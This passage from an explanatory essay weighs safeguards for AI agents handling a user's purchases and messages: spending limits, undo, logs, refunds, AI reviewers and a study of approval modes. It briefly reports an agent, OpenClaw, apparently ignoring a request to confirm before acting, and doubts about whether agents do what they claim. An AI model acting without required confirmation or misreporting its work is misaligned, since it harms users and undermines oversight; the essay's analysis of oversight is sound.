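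A *spending limit* caps the loss from errors, theft, a seller's tricks or any other cause. It has to cover a period as well as each purchase. If Ruth sets only a limit of €300 per purchase and the agent makes ten bad purchases before she notices, she could lose €3,000. A limit of €500 a month would cap her loss at €500 for that month. The limit is reliable only if the bank or payment system enforces it. An agent may misread or ignore a limit that is merely an instruction, as OpenClaw apparently ignored a request to confirm before acting. Spending limits also don't prevent other kinds of harm, such as the agent sending a tactless email.

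*Undo* helps only if the user notices the problem in time. If Ruth could reverse 90 percent of the harm from a mistake but notices only half of the mistakes before the deadline, she recovers

0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent

of what she would have lost. Some forms of undo cost almost nothing, such as keeping deleted files for a month or holding an email for ten minutes before sending it. Others are expensive. Suppose a refundable version of a €200 ticket costs €40 more. If the agent books the wrong ticket 2 percent of the time, the refundable fare saves Ruth an average of only

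0.02 × 0.45 × €200 = €1.80.

She should buy it if her clients often move meetings, but not just to guard against the agent. Undo also can't change the fact that a client has read a message or a stranger has read her bank statement.

An *activity log* lets Ruth see what happened, and it may be how she notices a mistake before the refund period ends. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67 percent of the 115 practitioners surveyed checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, and 74 percent reviewed its changes by hand. Yet 63 percent had doubts about whether agents do what they claim to be doing. A log that the surrounding software writes automatically deserves more trust than the agent's own account of its work. But a log doesn't prevent the first mistake, and a complete record of Ruth's emails and payments would be valuable to a thief.

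Refunds cover the customer's financial loss and resolve part of the dispute over who is responsible. Their cost depends almost entirely on the error rate. If each mistake costs $200, a full guarantee costs the company an average of $4 per task when 2 percent of tasks go wrong, and 20 cents when 0.1 percent do. Because an accurate agent is cheap to insure, a company that refuses to offer refunds may know that its agent makes more mistakes than customers realize.

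Full refunds would also give users less reason to check the agent's work. That is fine when the company bears the whole loss, but not when a mistake also harms someone else, such as a client left waiting at an airport, because the refund goes to Ruth, not the client.

### Being safer and feeling safer

A safeguard makes an agent safer if it lowers the expected harm. Combining the earlier formulas, the expected loss from a task is

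p(1 − d)(1 − r)c,

where *p* is the chance of an error, *d* the chance that someone or something catches it in time, *r* the share of the harm that can be undone, and *c* the cost. Automatic checks raise *d*, undo raises *r*, and spending limits lower the largest possible *c*. A refund leaves the total harm unchanged and moves the bill to the company, unless the prospect of paying leads the company to reduce *p*. Previews and logs lower the loss only if the user reads them and recognizes the problem. If she doesn't, they may still reassure her.

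Yan's experiment shows how much people's feeling of control can differ from their actual protection. The assistant asked some participants to approve each action, let others set standing rules, and asked another group only about actions that an AI reviewer had picked out. The table shows how many of the seven unrequested actions each group blocked.

| How participants controlled the assistant | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
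|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 60% | 18 |
| Decided on actions an AI reviewer picked out | 54% | 10 |
| Set their own rules | 40% | 11 |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, but all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them. In the group that set its own rules, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants had personally approved 133 of these when the assistant asked, so most did not happen because people had carelessly allowed everything in advance.

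Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, so they relaxed when the prompts came. The experiment can't confirm this, and Yan recruited some of the participants who wrote rules later than the rest. The difference from the group that approved everything was still large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Automatic checks can prevent harm without making people feel more in control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between answering many prompts and accepting an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. Cursor's experience suggests that such a reviewer need not interrupt users often. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and that only about 7 percent of conversations are interrupted, because the agent can often find a safer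 way to continue.

Ruth can supervise different tasks differently. She could leave routine bookings to an automatic check and a monthly spending limit, which work whether or not she is watching, and still review every message to a client before it goes out. She might not catch many errors, but she would choose the words sent under her name.
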